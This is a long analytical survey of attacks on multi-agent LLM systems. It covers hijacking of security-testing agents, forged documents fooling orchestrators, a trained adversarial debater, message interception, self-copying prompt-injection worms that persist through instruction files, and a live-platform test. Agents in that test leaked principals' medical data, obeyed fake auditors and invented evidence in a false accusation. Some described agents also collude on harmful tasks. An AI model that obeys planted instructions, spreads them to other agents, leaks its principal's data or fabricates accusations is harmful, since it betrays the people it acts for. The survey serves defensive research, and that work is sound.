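Agents that test security have some of the most powerful tools. They look for ways to break into a computer system, usually on behalf of its owner, and can run almost any command. They also have to explore systems that may be hostile.

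*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls the system an agent is examining, knows nothing about the agent and wants to take over the computer of the person running it. The researchers tested 12 open-source tools with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and switched on each tool's strongest protection.

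Pasquini and colleagues' attack gets an agent to run the attacker's code by setting up a deceptive situation on the system the agent is examining. The attack contains no explicit instructions to the agent, but exploits its drive to succeed at its test. The researchers report that this worked almost every time, and that the code could pass a frontier model's inspection.

Nine of the 12 tools run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the damage. The attacker's code starts there and may escape through the more privileged part of the tool that coordinates the agent. That part often holds the keys for the paid AI service, and changing its files can let the attacker return after the operator resets the sandbox. The attacker could take over the operator's own computer with 10 of the 12 tools, including seven of the nine with a sandbox.

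Tools that use a single agent have this weakness too. The attack succeeded against all three of them, and against seven of the nine tools that use several agents. The choice of model did not protect the other two, Artemis and STRIX. The attacker could also run code in their sandboxes, but the researchers found no reliable way to reach the operator's computer from there.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore recommend designing these tools as if the model were malicious, and giving it as few permissions and secrets as possible. They argue that this would also limit the damage from destructive mistakes an agent makes without an attacker.

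### Do aligned agents make an aligned system?

A group of agents can do harm even if every agent in it tries to serve the user and refuses to do harm. In the case of the false error on the provider's page, each agent did something reasonable given what it knew. A careful code agent arguably should not have run an unfamiliar program, but inspecting the program might not have helped, since Pasquini and colleagues' code got past frontier models that examined it.

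Wang and Mannby tested how much depends on the least careful agent. They asked two popular coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, questions about a store of files that included forged records. The genuine record was always there too. A careful reader could spot most of the forgeries because they predated the record they claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

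The orchestrator was a strong model, either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It either read the files itself or had to rely on a sub-agent, which ran on a cheaper model (Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Terra) or on the same model as the orchestrator. The table shows how many of 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery. Dashes mark untested combinations.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong with cheaper sub-agent | Strong with equal sub-agent |
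|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, false correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, false correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |

Delegating to a cheaper sub-agent clearly increased errors, while delegating to an equally strong one didn't. But the results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, because with five forged documents, Claude Code made far fewer errors than Haiku did alone. According to the abstract, the strong models also made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials when they read the files themselves. That count excludes the false corrections, which fooled GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time.

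Part of the trouble was that Haiku's reports often left out warning signs. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 22% of the runs where the report contained the warning and 64% of those where it didn't. It also made about half as many tool calls when it delegated, which may mean that it checked less. In a smaller test, adding a sceptical verifier, which knew only that the files might be unreliable, cut the errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

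These attacks changed an answer rather than an action, so they are not hijackings themselves, but an orchestrator that acts on a false answer could do as much damage as a hijacked one. The same attack failed in a code repository, where the orchestrator could easily check the claim.

Better agents would help against forgeries that contain detectable mistakes. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws from the false correction, Opus 5 without any sub-agent accepted it in 175 of 180 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it every time. Nothing in the files showed that the correction was forged, so the models would have needed evidence from outside them to detect the forgery.

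Protecting each agent separately can also fail when one agent passes outside data to another, which treats it as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with a defence called CaMeL that stops outside data from changing that agent's plan. The orchestrator copied text from a database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

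## How hostile agents and altered messages spoil or stall joint work

An attacker who steals no data and runs no code can still ruin a group of agents' work. Suppose the hospital's agents have to choose a home-care provider by noon. A rival provider could gain by talking them into a worse choice, or by keeping them busy until the best provider's last place is taken. In *Terrarium*, one hostile agent barely lowered the quality of the schedules, but it may only have posted preset text. Later experiments used more capable attackers.

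### An insider that argues for the wrong answer

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Developers use debates to correct mistakes, but agents may also change their answers in response to bad arguments.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, put one hostile agent among three honest ones and gave them 400 multiple-choice questions from an academic test. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The attacker ran on an even smaller model and had a particular wrong answer to promote for each question. Only the honest agents' final answers counted.

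The researchers trained the attacker in three steps:

1. They used about 3,000 recorded debates to train a simulation of how the honest agents respond to messages.
2. The attacker practised on the simulation and earned a reward when the simulated agents moved towards the wrong answer. About 3,000 real debates then refined it.
3. In each round of a test debate, the attacker drafted several messages, used the simulation to predict their effects and sent the most promising one.

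Without an attacker, the honest agents got 68.9% of their answers right. An untrained attacker reduced this to 61.0%, the strongest earlier method to 42.8%, and the new method to 25.4%. The new method's attacker had learned to present derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong answer and to claim that the group already agreed on that answer.

A language model that read the transcripts identified the attacker in only 13.0% of debates. It also accused someone in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker, so its accusations were very unreliable.

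The attacker had advantages that a stranger would lack, including past transcripts and the honest agents' instructions, but rewording those instructions hardly weakened the attack. In a separate game about agreeing on a number, the attack worked on five of six other models and failed on Gemma-3-12B.

Training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without an attacker raised their accuracy under attack to 68.8%. They also did slightly better than before when nobody attacked (71.3%), which suggests the training didn't make them too stubborn to accept honest corrections. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against these agents, so an attacker that adapts to them might still succeed.

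### Rewriting messages in transit

An attacker who controls a communication channel can attack a group of agents without joining it. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker intercepts the messages sent to one honest agent, the victim, and can't interfere with anything else. The attacker uses a language model to read each intercepted message, assess how well the previous attempt worked and write a new instruction that suits the victim's role. The victim's replies then spread the effect to the other agents.

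The researchers tested three goals: changing the answer to a question, adding an unwanted function to a program, and making the group refuse to help. The table shows success rates for agents built with AutoGen and running on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

| Goal | Chain | Tree | Everyone linked | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a biology answer | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
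| Add a function that scans file names | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refuse a biology question | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

A chain of agents does badly because the agents downstream don't see the original message. When all the agents can talk to each other, they have a chance to notice a strange answer. They are less likely to object to an extra function in a program, perhaps because the program still does what the user wanted.

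The changed answers were unusually easy to spot. The questions had only four options, A to D, but the attacker had to move each answer four letters along the alphabet, turning A into E. A simple program could have rejected every changed answer. A plausible wrong answer would have passed that check and might have fooled more of the agents.

The attack's success also depended on when the victim spoke. When all the agents could talk to each other, intercepting messages to the third speaker instead of the second raised the success rate for changing answers from 43.9% to 95.3%, probably because less discussion remained to correct the error.

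He and colleagues also attacked two systems that write software. On MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, at least 75% of attacks succeeded whichever agent they targeted. On ChatDev, attacks through the chief executive or chief product officer agents never worked, while attacks through the chief technology officer or programmer agents worked 45% to 69% of the time. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which left the first two agents little opportunity to influence the code.

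### Saboteurs, colluders and impostors

*TAMAS* compares attacks by insiders with attacks through requests and tools. It simulates five workplaces, in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, each with four agents. Each workplace faces six types of attack, with ten cases of each type, for a total of 300 cases. The researchers ran these cases on ten models from 2025 or earlier, all since replaced.

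They tried three ways of connecting the agents in AutoGen: an orchestrator, a fixed order of turns, and handoffs in which each agent chooses the next. These are the average success rates across the ten models:

| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request falsely attributed to an authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
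| Instruction planted in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent sabotages the work | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents collude on a harmful task | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Two similar agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The orchestrator helped most against planted instructions and made little difference against impersonation or a single agent sabotaging the work. With GPT-4o, groups with an orchestrator also completed more harmless tasks (79%) than groups that took fixed turns (49%) or handed work to one another (44%).

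The low collusion rates are misleading. The agents almost never refused to take part, so their failures mostly reflect a lack of skill. In several cases, one colluder did its part of the harmful task but the other failed, which lowered the score. More capable models might collude more successfully unless they also refuse more often.

### Which arrangements withstand a bad member?

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems and measured how far performance fell on coding, mathematics, translation and judging text. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

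| Arrangement | How it works | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A senior agent compares or directs the others' work | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents discuss the work as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The 5.5% doesn't match the paper's conclusion, which gives falls of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, depending on how the researchers introduced the errors. Hierarchical systems had the smallest falls in every set of figures, but the hierarchy may not be the cause. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the one that wrote the code. In one of the hierarchical systems, it was one of two debaters answering the same question, so the judge always had another answer to choose from. A linear system with two independent coders might do just as well.

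Attacks on a hierarchy also do more damage when they target agents nearer the top. When Huang and colleagues corrupted MetaGPT's product manager, the coding score was 22.0, compared with 26.8 when they corrupted its engineer. In a tree of agents, He and colleagues changed 67.4% of answers by intercepting messages to a parent agent and 40.7% by intercepting messages to one of its children. In the number game, Ju and colleagues' insider did the most damage when it could reach every honest agent and none when it could reach only one.

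Having agents check each other's work helped a great deal. In a linear coding system, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector to correct messages brought the score back to 75.0. However, the inspector was never compromised, and an attacker who took it over could rewrite every message in the system.

The agents sometimes accepted claims in place of evidence. In one example, an agent rejected faulty code, then approved it when it came back with the same error and a comment claiming the bug was gone.

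### Why three generals fail with one traitor

Computer scientists studied unreliable participants long before language models. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and some of the generals may be traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
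- If the commander is loyal, they follow the commander's order.

With three generals and one traitor, no solution exists. Lieutenant 1 can't distinguish these two situations:

| Traitor | Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2's report to Lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "The order was to retreat" (a lie) |
| Commander | Attack | Retreat | "The order was to retreat" (the truth) |

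In the first situation the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the second situation from the first, and so has to attack there too. But in the second situation Lieutenant 2 is also loyal. The commander tells Lieutenant 2 to retreat, while Lieutenant 1 reports being told to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey the commander and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks the first condition.

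Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they received and follow the majority. If one of them lies, the two true reports still form a majority. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

In general, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f were enough, three generals could each simulate f of them and so reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible.

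Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. Lieutenant 2 can no longer lie about the order, and the lieutenants can detect a commander who signs two contradictory orders. In that case, they follow a default they agreed on in advance. Signatures on agents' messages would likewise expose changes by an Agent-in-the-Middle, although the attacker could still drop or delay the messages.

The bound is based on the number of participants, so relying on it also means assuming that each one is a separate party. Seven honest agents can tolerate three traitors, because the total of 10 meets the required 3 × 3 + 1. An attacker who registers a fourth false account exceeds the limit, because tolerating four traitors requires 13 agents and the group has only 11.

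### What carries over to language models

The proof depends on a traitor telling different generals different things. A traitor cannot do this when agents communicate through a shared board where everyone reads the same posts, as long as whoever runs the board is honest.

Ju and colleagues' group satisfied the bound, with four members and one traitor, but the attacker still won most of the debates. The generals' problem is about agreeing on what someone sent, so agents can still reach agreement when an attacker persuades every honest agent to choose the same wrong answer.

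Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That argument fails if the traitors can change the loyal generals' minds before the vote. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes a fixed, known number of traitors, whereas an attacker may take over more agents as time goes on.

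Correlated errors weaken voting even when every agent is honest. If five agents each have a 20% chance of error and err independently, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that this was more common among more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got an answer wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. An attacker who promotes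 a mistake that the models already tend to make may need to persuade very few of them.

Mixing different models can help honest agents resist a hostile one. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often at least one honest agent switched to a wrong answer on hard mathematics problems that all the honest agents had first got right. With three honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B, this happened 13.6% of the time. Turning one copy hostile raised the rate to 30.8%. Replacing one of the two remaining honest copies with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, reduced it to 6.1%.

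Part of that improvement comes from having one fewer Llama to mislead. If the two copies switched independently, each did so about 17% of the time, and replacing one with a model that never switched would have left the rate at about 17%. The further drop to 6.1% suggests that gpt-oss-120b also helped keep the remaining Llama from switching, though perhaps because it is a stronger model, not because it is a different one. Adding gpt-oss-120b helped only when it was honest. In a group with two honest Llamas, the honest agents' final accuracy was 71% with an honest gpt-oss-120b and 22% with a hostile one, compared with 42% for three honest Llamas.

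**Weighing answers by confidence** is risky if agents report their own confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, gave seven agents 30 common-sense questions, with one hostile agent that always claimed complete confidence. When the agents relied on these claims, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. When each agent scored the others' answers itself and ignored the worst, accuracy was 69.5%.

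Such scoring works less well against a skilled persuader. In Ju and colleagues' debates, it raised accuracy under attack only from 25.4% to 36.8%, probably because agents give high scores to arguments that persuade them. In their number game, scoring cut the rate of agreement from 45.8% to 25.1% even with no attacker.

### Keeping a group from deciding

Groups of agents often fail to agree even when no attacker is present. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with, and no agent had a preference among them. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models from 2025. In 600 runs with no attacker, they reached a valid agreement within the 50-round limit only 41.6% of the time. Merely telling agents on the larger model that traitors might be present reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

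When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. The researchers had told the attackers to prevent agreement, and the voting rule made this easier. Two thirds of all the agents had to vote to stop, so four attackers could block a decision unless all eight honest agents voted to stop. The result therefore doesn't show that stalling a group is always easier than misleading it.

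### The cost of rereading

An attacker can also slow a group by giving it too much to read. Suppose ten agents share a board, and one of them posts 2,000 tokens of plausible but useless text in each of six rounds. The other nine reread the whole board every round. Each reader processes 2,000 of the attacker's tokens in the first round, 4,000 in the second and 12,000 in the sixth. For all nine readers, the total is

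9 × 2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 378,000

The attacker writes 12,000 tokens and the readers process 378,000, or 31.5 times as many. With n readers and T rounds, the ratio is n(T + 1)/2, so each token the attacker writes causes more reading in larger groups and longer discussions. Limiting the length of posts reduces the total but not the ratio. If the agents read only new posts, the total falls to 108,000. The bill may rise more slowly than these figures suggest, since many AI services charge less for text they have recently processed.

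*Terrarium*'s flooding attack went further and overfilled the model's context window. A large window is harder to fill. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example, can take in a million tokens, so the attacker would need about 500 posts of this length. The group would notice the cost and delay long before then.

### Blocking that spreads

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a message that stops agents from doing anything useful and makes them spread it. An agent that follows the message repeats it both into its own context, which keeps the agent stuck, and to its neighbours, which then get stuck too. The text can look harmless, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may not refuse it.

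In groups of ten where every agent could see the chat history, the new attack blocked 30% to 92% of agents, depending on the model and framework. A cruder attack, which told agents to repeat an action and pass the request on, blocked 31% to 64%, and in smaller groups it sometimes blocked more agents than the new attack. The tests used four models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

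The new attack had a clearer advantage when each agent could reach only some of the others:

| Layout | Agents blocked | Turns to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 92% to 98% | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| Cycle | 85% to 98% | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| Chain | 78% to 88% | 5.5 to 6.7 |
| Tree | 57% to 92% | 4.9 to 7.6 |
| Random links | 67% to 75% | 5.8 to 6.3 |

The star layout, in which every agent connects to one central agent, was the most vulnerable. A central agent can help a group reject a bad answer, but it can also pass a blocking message to everyone. *CORBA* didn't measure how long a group stays blocked or what is needed to restart the group. Software that prevents agents from forwarding near-identical messages would probably stop this version of the attack, though paraphrased messages might get past it.

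### Long delays with the right answer

Some attacks let the agent finish its task correctly but make it do far too much work. *OTora* gets an agent to open an outside source chosen by the attacker, which contains material that requires lengthy reasoning. This made tasks take more than ten times as long without making the answers less accurate. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) prolongs the exchange between an agent and a tool. Limiting the length of each reply doesn't prevent this, because the attack adds more replies. In tests on six models, the agents still completed most tasks, and common filters and monitors rarely flagged the attack. Two agents that keep answering each other, as Ash and Flux did for nine days, can waste resources in much the same way without a malicious tool.

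*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) argues that most attacks of this kind on chatbots slow only the attacker. Modern systems process many requests together, so short requests needn't wait for a long one to finish. But when an agent reads planted text, the slow request belongs to the agent's user, who then has to wait for it.

### Telling an attack from congestion

A slow group may simply be using a busy service. The time a model takes to respond is roughly

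number of tokens × time per token

plus any time spent waiting in a queue or for tools. Congestion raises the time per token. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* found that this closely tracks how much memory is in use on the shared processors. Induced reasoning and endless exchanges raise the number of tokens instead. If the hospital's agents suddenly use ten times as many tokens on routine bookings while the time per token stays the same, congestion is an unlikely explanation.

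Higher token use doesn't prove an attack, since the task may be harder or honest agents may disagree. A better test is to rerun the task without the suspicious page or participant and see whether the delay disappears. An attack on the service itself can look just like congestion, so the service's operator would have to check whether a few accounts were causing most of the load.

### When delay is the only harm

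Some attacks only delay the agents, which still reach the right decision, but too late or at too high a cost. For example, slowing a 40-second booking tenfold adds six minutes, which could lose a home-care place that the provider holds for only five minutes.

The hospital could set a deadline and a default, as the generals did. For example, the nurse could take over if the agents haven't decided by 11:45. The default should not be something an attacker wants. If the system chose the rival provider whenever time ran out, the rival could get the outcome it wanted just by keeping the agents talking until the deadline.

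## Attacks that pass from one agent to the next

The blocking message in *CORBA* spread because each agent that followed it also sent it on. A message that spreads this way can carry other instructions, such as to steal data, and can reach agents that never read anything from the attacker directly. Researchers call these messages worms, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to another.

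### From simulated email to working agent software

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, attacked email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks for a draft, the software looks up related emails in the mailbox and adds them to the model's context. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker sends an email that contains instructions, and the recipient's assistant stores it.
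2. The recipient later asks for a draft, and the software retrieves the attacker's email because it seems relevant.
3. The model follows the instructions and copies them into the draft, along with private details from other emails.
4. The recipient sends the draft, and the next person's assistant stores it.

The researchers simulated this with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. When the software retrieved 20 emails at a time, about one in five replies contained both the instructions and private data. The attack's success depended heavily on whether the software retrieved the attacker's email. In a test where the software retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the attacker's email 77.1% of the time when that email opened with a description of Enron, but only 19.5% of the time when it opened with a generic greeting.

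In a test that skipped the retrieval step and gave each assistant the infected email directly, the instructions copied themselves more than 90% of the time until the 11th hop from one mailbox to the next. The private details went to the victims' contacts, not to the attacker, and anyone who read the draft before sending it would probably have noticed them. The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now obsolete. A filter that checked whether the model's output copied its input detected all the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless emails.

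*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether an attack on a group of agents needs to copy itself. The agents worked in a line, and the first one read a document from outside. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an attack that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Copying mattered less when every agent could read the whole conversation. It even slightly lowered the success rate of data theft by larger groups, perhaps because the agents had to reproduce the attack text as well as do their parts of the theft.

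The attack worked better on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5, though both models are now obsolete. GPT-4o was better at recognising the attack, but it also made fewer mistakes when it carried out the instructions.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack, first called ClawWorm, on OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Every OpenClaw agent has an instruction file that loads whenever the agent restarts. An infected agent advises a newcomer to add setup steps to its own instruction file. If the newcomer agrees, it will run the attacker's command at every restart, even after the conversation ends, and give the same advice to other agents it meets.

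The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent changed its file, ran the command after a restart and then passed the instructions on in reply to an ordinary message. Attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, each of which allowed up to three attempts. The success rate ranged from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. On the first attempt alone, it was 22% on Kimi-K2.5 and 62% on Minimax-M2.5.

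Blocking unapproved commands stopped the attacker's command from running, but the agents still changed their files and infected others about as often as before. Running the agents' tools in a sandbox stopped the spread, because the software discarded the changes to the instruction file. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had the sandbox turned on. Warnings in the agents' instructions were less effective, and even the most specific warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

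Other frameworks besides OpenClaw have this weakness. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) passed a similar attack through three agents in a row on each of three frameworks, and from one framework to another. The attack needed no human action after the first message, because the software regularly ran the agents to check for work. A less powerful agent also passed the attacker's instructions to a more powerful one, which ran them. Zha and Wang report 100% success on two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't give the number of trials.

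### When does a message keep spreading?

Suppose each affected agent sends a message to k new agents, and each of those complies with probability p. One affected agent then affects kp others on average. After n rounds, the expected number of newly affected agents is

(kp)ⁿ

The number grows if kp is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. For example, if k = 5 and p = 0.3, then kp = 1.5, and the tenth round affects about 58 agents. If better models reduce p to 0.1, then kp = 0.5, and the message will almost certainly have died out by the tenth round.

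A message can die out even when kp is above 1, because the first few agents may all refuse. With k = 5 and p = 0.3, it dies out about 32% of the time. Growth slows once most agents have already received the message.

Lee and Tiwari saw attacks both die out and spread to every agent in a simulated town where agents talked in random pairs. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen partly by a model's rating of their importance. The model rated the attack an average of 1.94 out of 10, so agents stopped recalling it and it died out after about three turns. When the researchers changed the text to manipulate the rating, the attack reached everyone in a town of 10 by turn 4.7 and everyone in a town of 50 by about turn 10.7. The larger town took only about twice as long because each newly affected agent could affect others.

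In a single relay, each agent contacts only one other, so kp can't exceed 1 and the first refusal ends the chain. If each agent complies 90% of the time, the message has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of getting through six hops.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often their attack survived each hop in chains of up to five. The last column below shows the chance of surviving all five, assuming the hops are independent.

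| How the instructions travel | Success per hop | Chance of surviving five hops |
|---|---|---|
| In an add-on package that agents recommend | 96% | 82% |
| On a web page that agents share | 86% | 47% |
| As text in a message | 74% | 22% |

Packages and web pages stay the same however many agents recommend them, but text in a message changes as each agent rewrites it. An order from a coordinator may become a suggestion from a colleague. If this makes later hops harder than earlier ones, the real chance of a text attack succeeding may be lower than 22%.

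Zhang and colleagues project that their attack could infect most of 40,000 agents running Minimax-M2.5 within seven or eight rounds. The projection assumes that each agent meets five others (k = 5), which they didn't measure. It also uses the success rate after three attempts, in a test environment without the competing messages of a busy chat. With Kimi-K2.5's first-attempt success rate, kp would be only 5 × 0.22 = 1.1. If each agent met four others, kp would be 0.88 and the attack would die out.

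Safer models may not be enough if each agent reaches many others at once. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the number of agents minus one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates that kp exceeds 1 on such a forum with more than ten agents, even for the most resistant current model it considers. But the calculation uses success rates for prompt injection in general, and an agent that follows a planted instruction may not always repeat it to others.

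### Microsoft Research's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research looked for attacks of this kind on its internal platform in April 2026. The platform had more than 100 agents, each of which acted for a person and became active every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and spend money. They had accumulated weeks of conversation, and other agents' votes determined their reputations. The platform's existing protections included limits on tool use, a 30-minute wait between posts and restrictions on agents with poor reputations.

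An attacker sent one agent in a test group of six a message that presented a theft as a relay game. The message asked the agent to look up private data about its principal's wallet, send the data back, and pass the instructions on to another agent of its choice. All six agents complied. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' principals paid for.

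If each agent had a 61% chance of complying, all six would do so only about 5% of the time. One complete run therefore suggests that the agents were quite likely to comply, unless Microsoft Research had tried several versions that failed. It doesn't say how many it tried. Each agent passed the message to only one other, so the test also doesn't show how quickly an attack could spread if agents forwarded it to several others.

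**A false accusation.** The attacker persuaded one agent, called Bob in the write-up, to post a claim that another agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of these agents invented further evidence, claiming for example that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Bob's principal hadn't written or approved the accusation, and nothing visible linked the accusation to the attacker.

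Bob wrote 108 of the comments, more than a third, so the total overstates how many agents took up the claim. It is also hard to tell how unusual the reaction was without knowing how many comments a harmless post would have attracted.

An attacker posed as three auditors and sent messages to several agents. One target received all three auditors' messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been talking to privately, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another target ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own instructions, which gave the attacker some control over it. Some agents refused, and one wrote that agreement among several senders does not prove their authority.

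An attacker got private data from one agent by using a second agent as an unwitting go-between. The first agent held its principal's medical schedule and other personal details. The attacker never contacted the first agent directly, but told the second agent that it was the first agent's "onboarding buddy" and should find out about the first agent's setup. The second agent turned this short request into its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the first agent revealed a disability accommodation, the medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, and the second agent passed them all to the attacker.

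The go-between made the attack more convincing by rewriting the request, much as GPT-4.1-mini removed the suspicious wording from planted instructions in *OMNI-LEAK*. Other agents passed fake security alerts to their own principals, so the attacker could also reach people through agents those people trusted.

Microsoft Research presents these as case studies. It ran no control groups and reports no overall success rates, so the results show that the attacks can work on a live platform but not how often they succeed.

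### Can warnings spread too?

A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. According to Microsoft Research, some new agents picked up these norms before anyone attacked them.

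A good warning reduces p in the spreading condition for every agent that reads it. If an attack has k = 5 and p = 0.3, warnings that cut p by a little more than a third would bring kp below 1 and stop the spread, even if they didn't persuade every agent.

But the evidence that the manifesto caused the refusals is weak. The agents may have become more cautious because they had seen the earlier attacks, or because later attempts were less convincing. A fair test would show the manifesto to a random half of the agents and then attack them all.

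Warnings can also do harm. The false accusation against Charlie was a security warning, and in *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash sent a made-up accusation to its full contact list. General advice, such as not to share private data with anyone who claims to be an auditor, is safer to pass on than a claim about a particular agent, because it doesn't damage anyone's reputation even if it is unnecessary.

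### Do several attackers do better than one?

The three false auditors seem to contradict *SwarmLeak*, in which four coordinated attackers did no better than one. But the two studies tested different things:

| | Ordinary work request | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker identity | Farajidizaji and colleagues | Neither |
| Several identities working together | Farajidizaji and colleagues | Microsoft Research |

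Microsoft Research did not compare this attack with one that used a single false auditor. One agent with an official-sounding name and a story about an audit might have obtained the same information. If so, the attack succeeded because of the false authority, and the extra identities made no difference.

The *SwarmLeak* rules barred that kind of story, and the team had to plan within the same token budget as the single attacker. The auditors faced neither restriction.

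False corroboration is likely to help an attacker. Suppose an agent thinks an audit has a 10% chance of being real, and that each confirmation is three times as likely if the audit is real as if it isn't. One confirmation raises the probability to 25%, and three independent confirmations raise it to 75%. But if one person controls all three accounts that sent them, the second and third confirmations add no evidence, and the agent should stay at 25%.

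*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates this mistake and finds that it can produce large errors, which grow quickly as more reports come from the same source. The simulation assumes how the reports depend on one another, so it can't show whether real agents make the mistake.

An experiment could settle the question by filling in the table, using the same target models and private data throughout. Either one false auditor would send three messages or three would send one each, so that the number of messages stayed equal. The three would vouch for each other in one version and not mention each other in another, to separate the effect of vouching from the effect of having more auditors. The researchers would repeat this with ordinary work requests. They would also include some genuine audits that the agents could verify, because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would look ideal.

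If the true success rates were 40% for one auditor and 55% for three, the researchers would need about 175 independent runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If three auditors did better only when they vouched for each other, both existing results could be right. If one auditor did just as well as three, the story about the audit would be the more likely explanation for Microsoft Research's result. A separate comparison with larger token budgets would show whether using tokens for planning held back the team in *SwarmLeak*.

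### Why no single agent sees the whole attack

An agent sees the messages it receives and what its own tools return. In the case of the medical details, the first agent saw friendly questions from another agent. The go-between saw a request to help a newcomer and the newcomer's answers. The go-between didn't know why the attacker wanted those answers, and its principal didn't know it was involved. Only someone who could compare both conversations would have seen that the attacker's request led to the questions and that the answers went back to the attacker.

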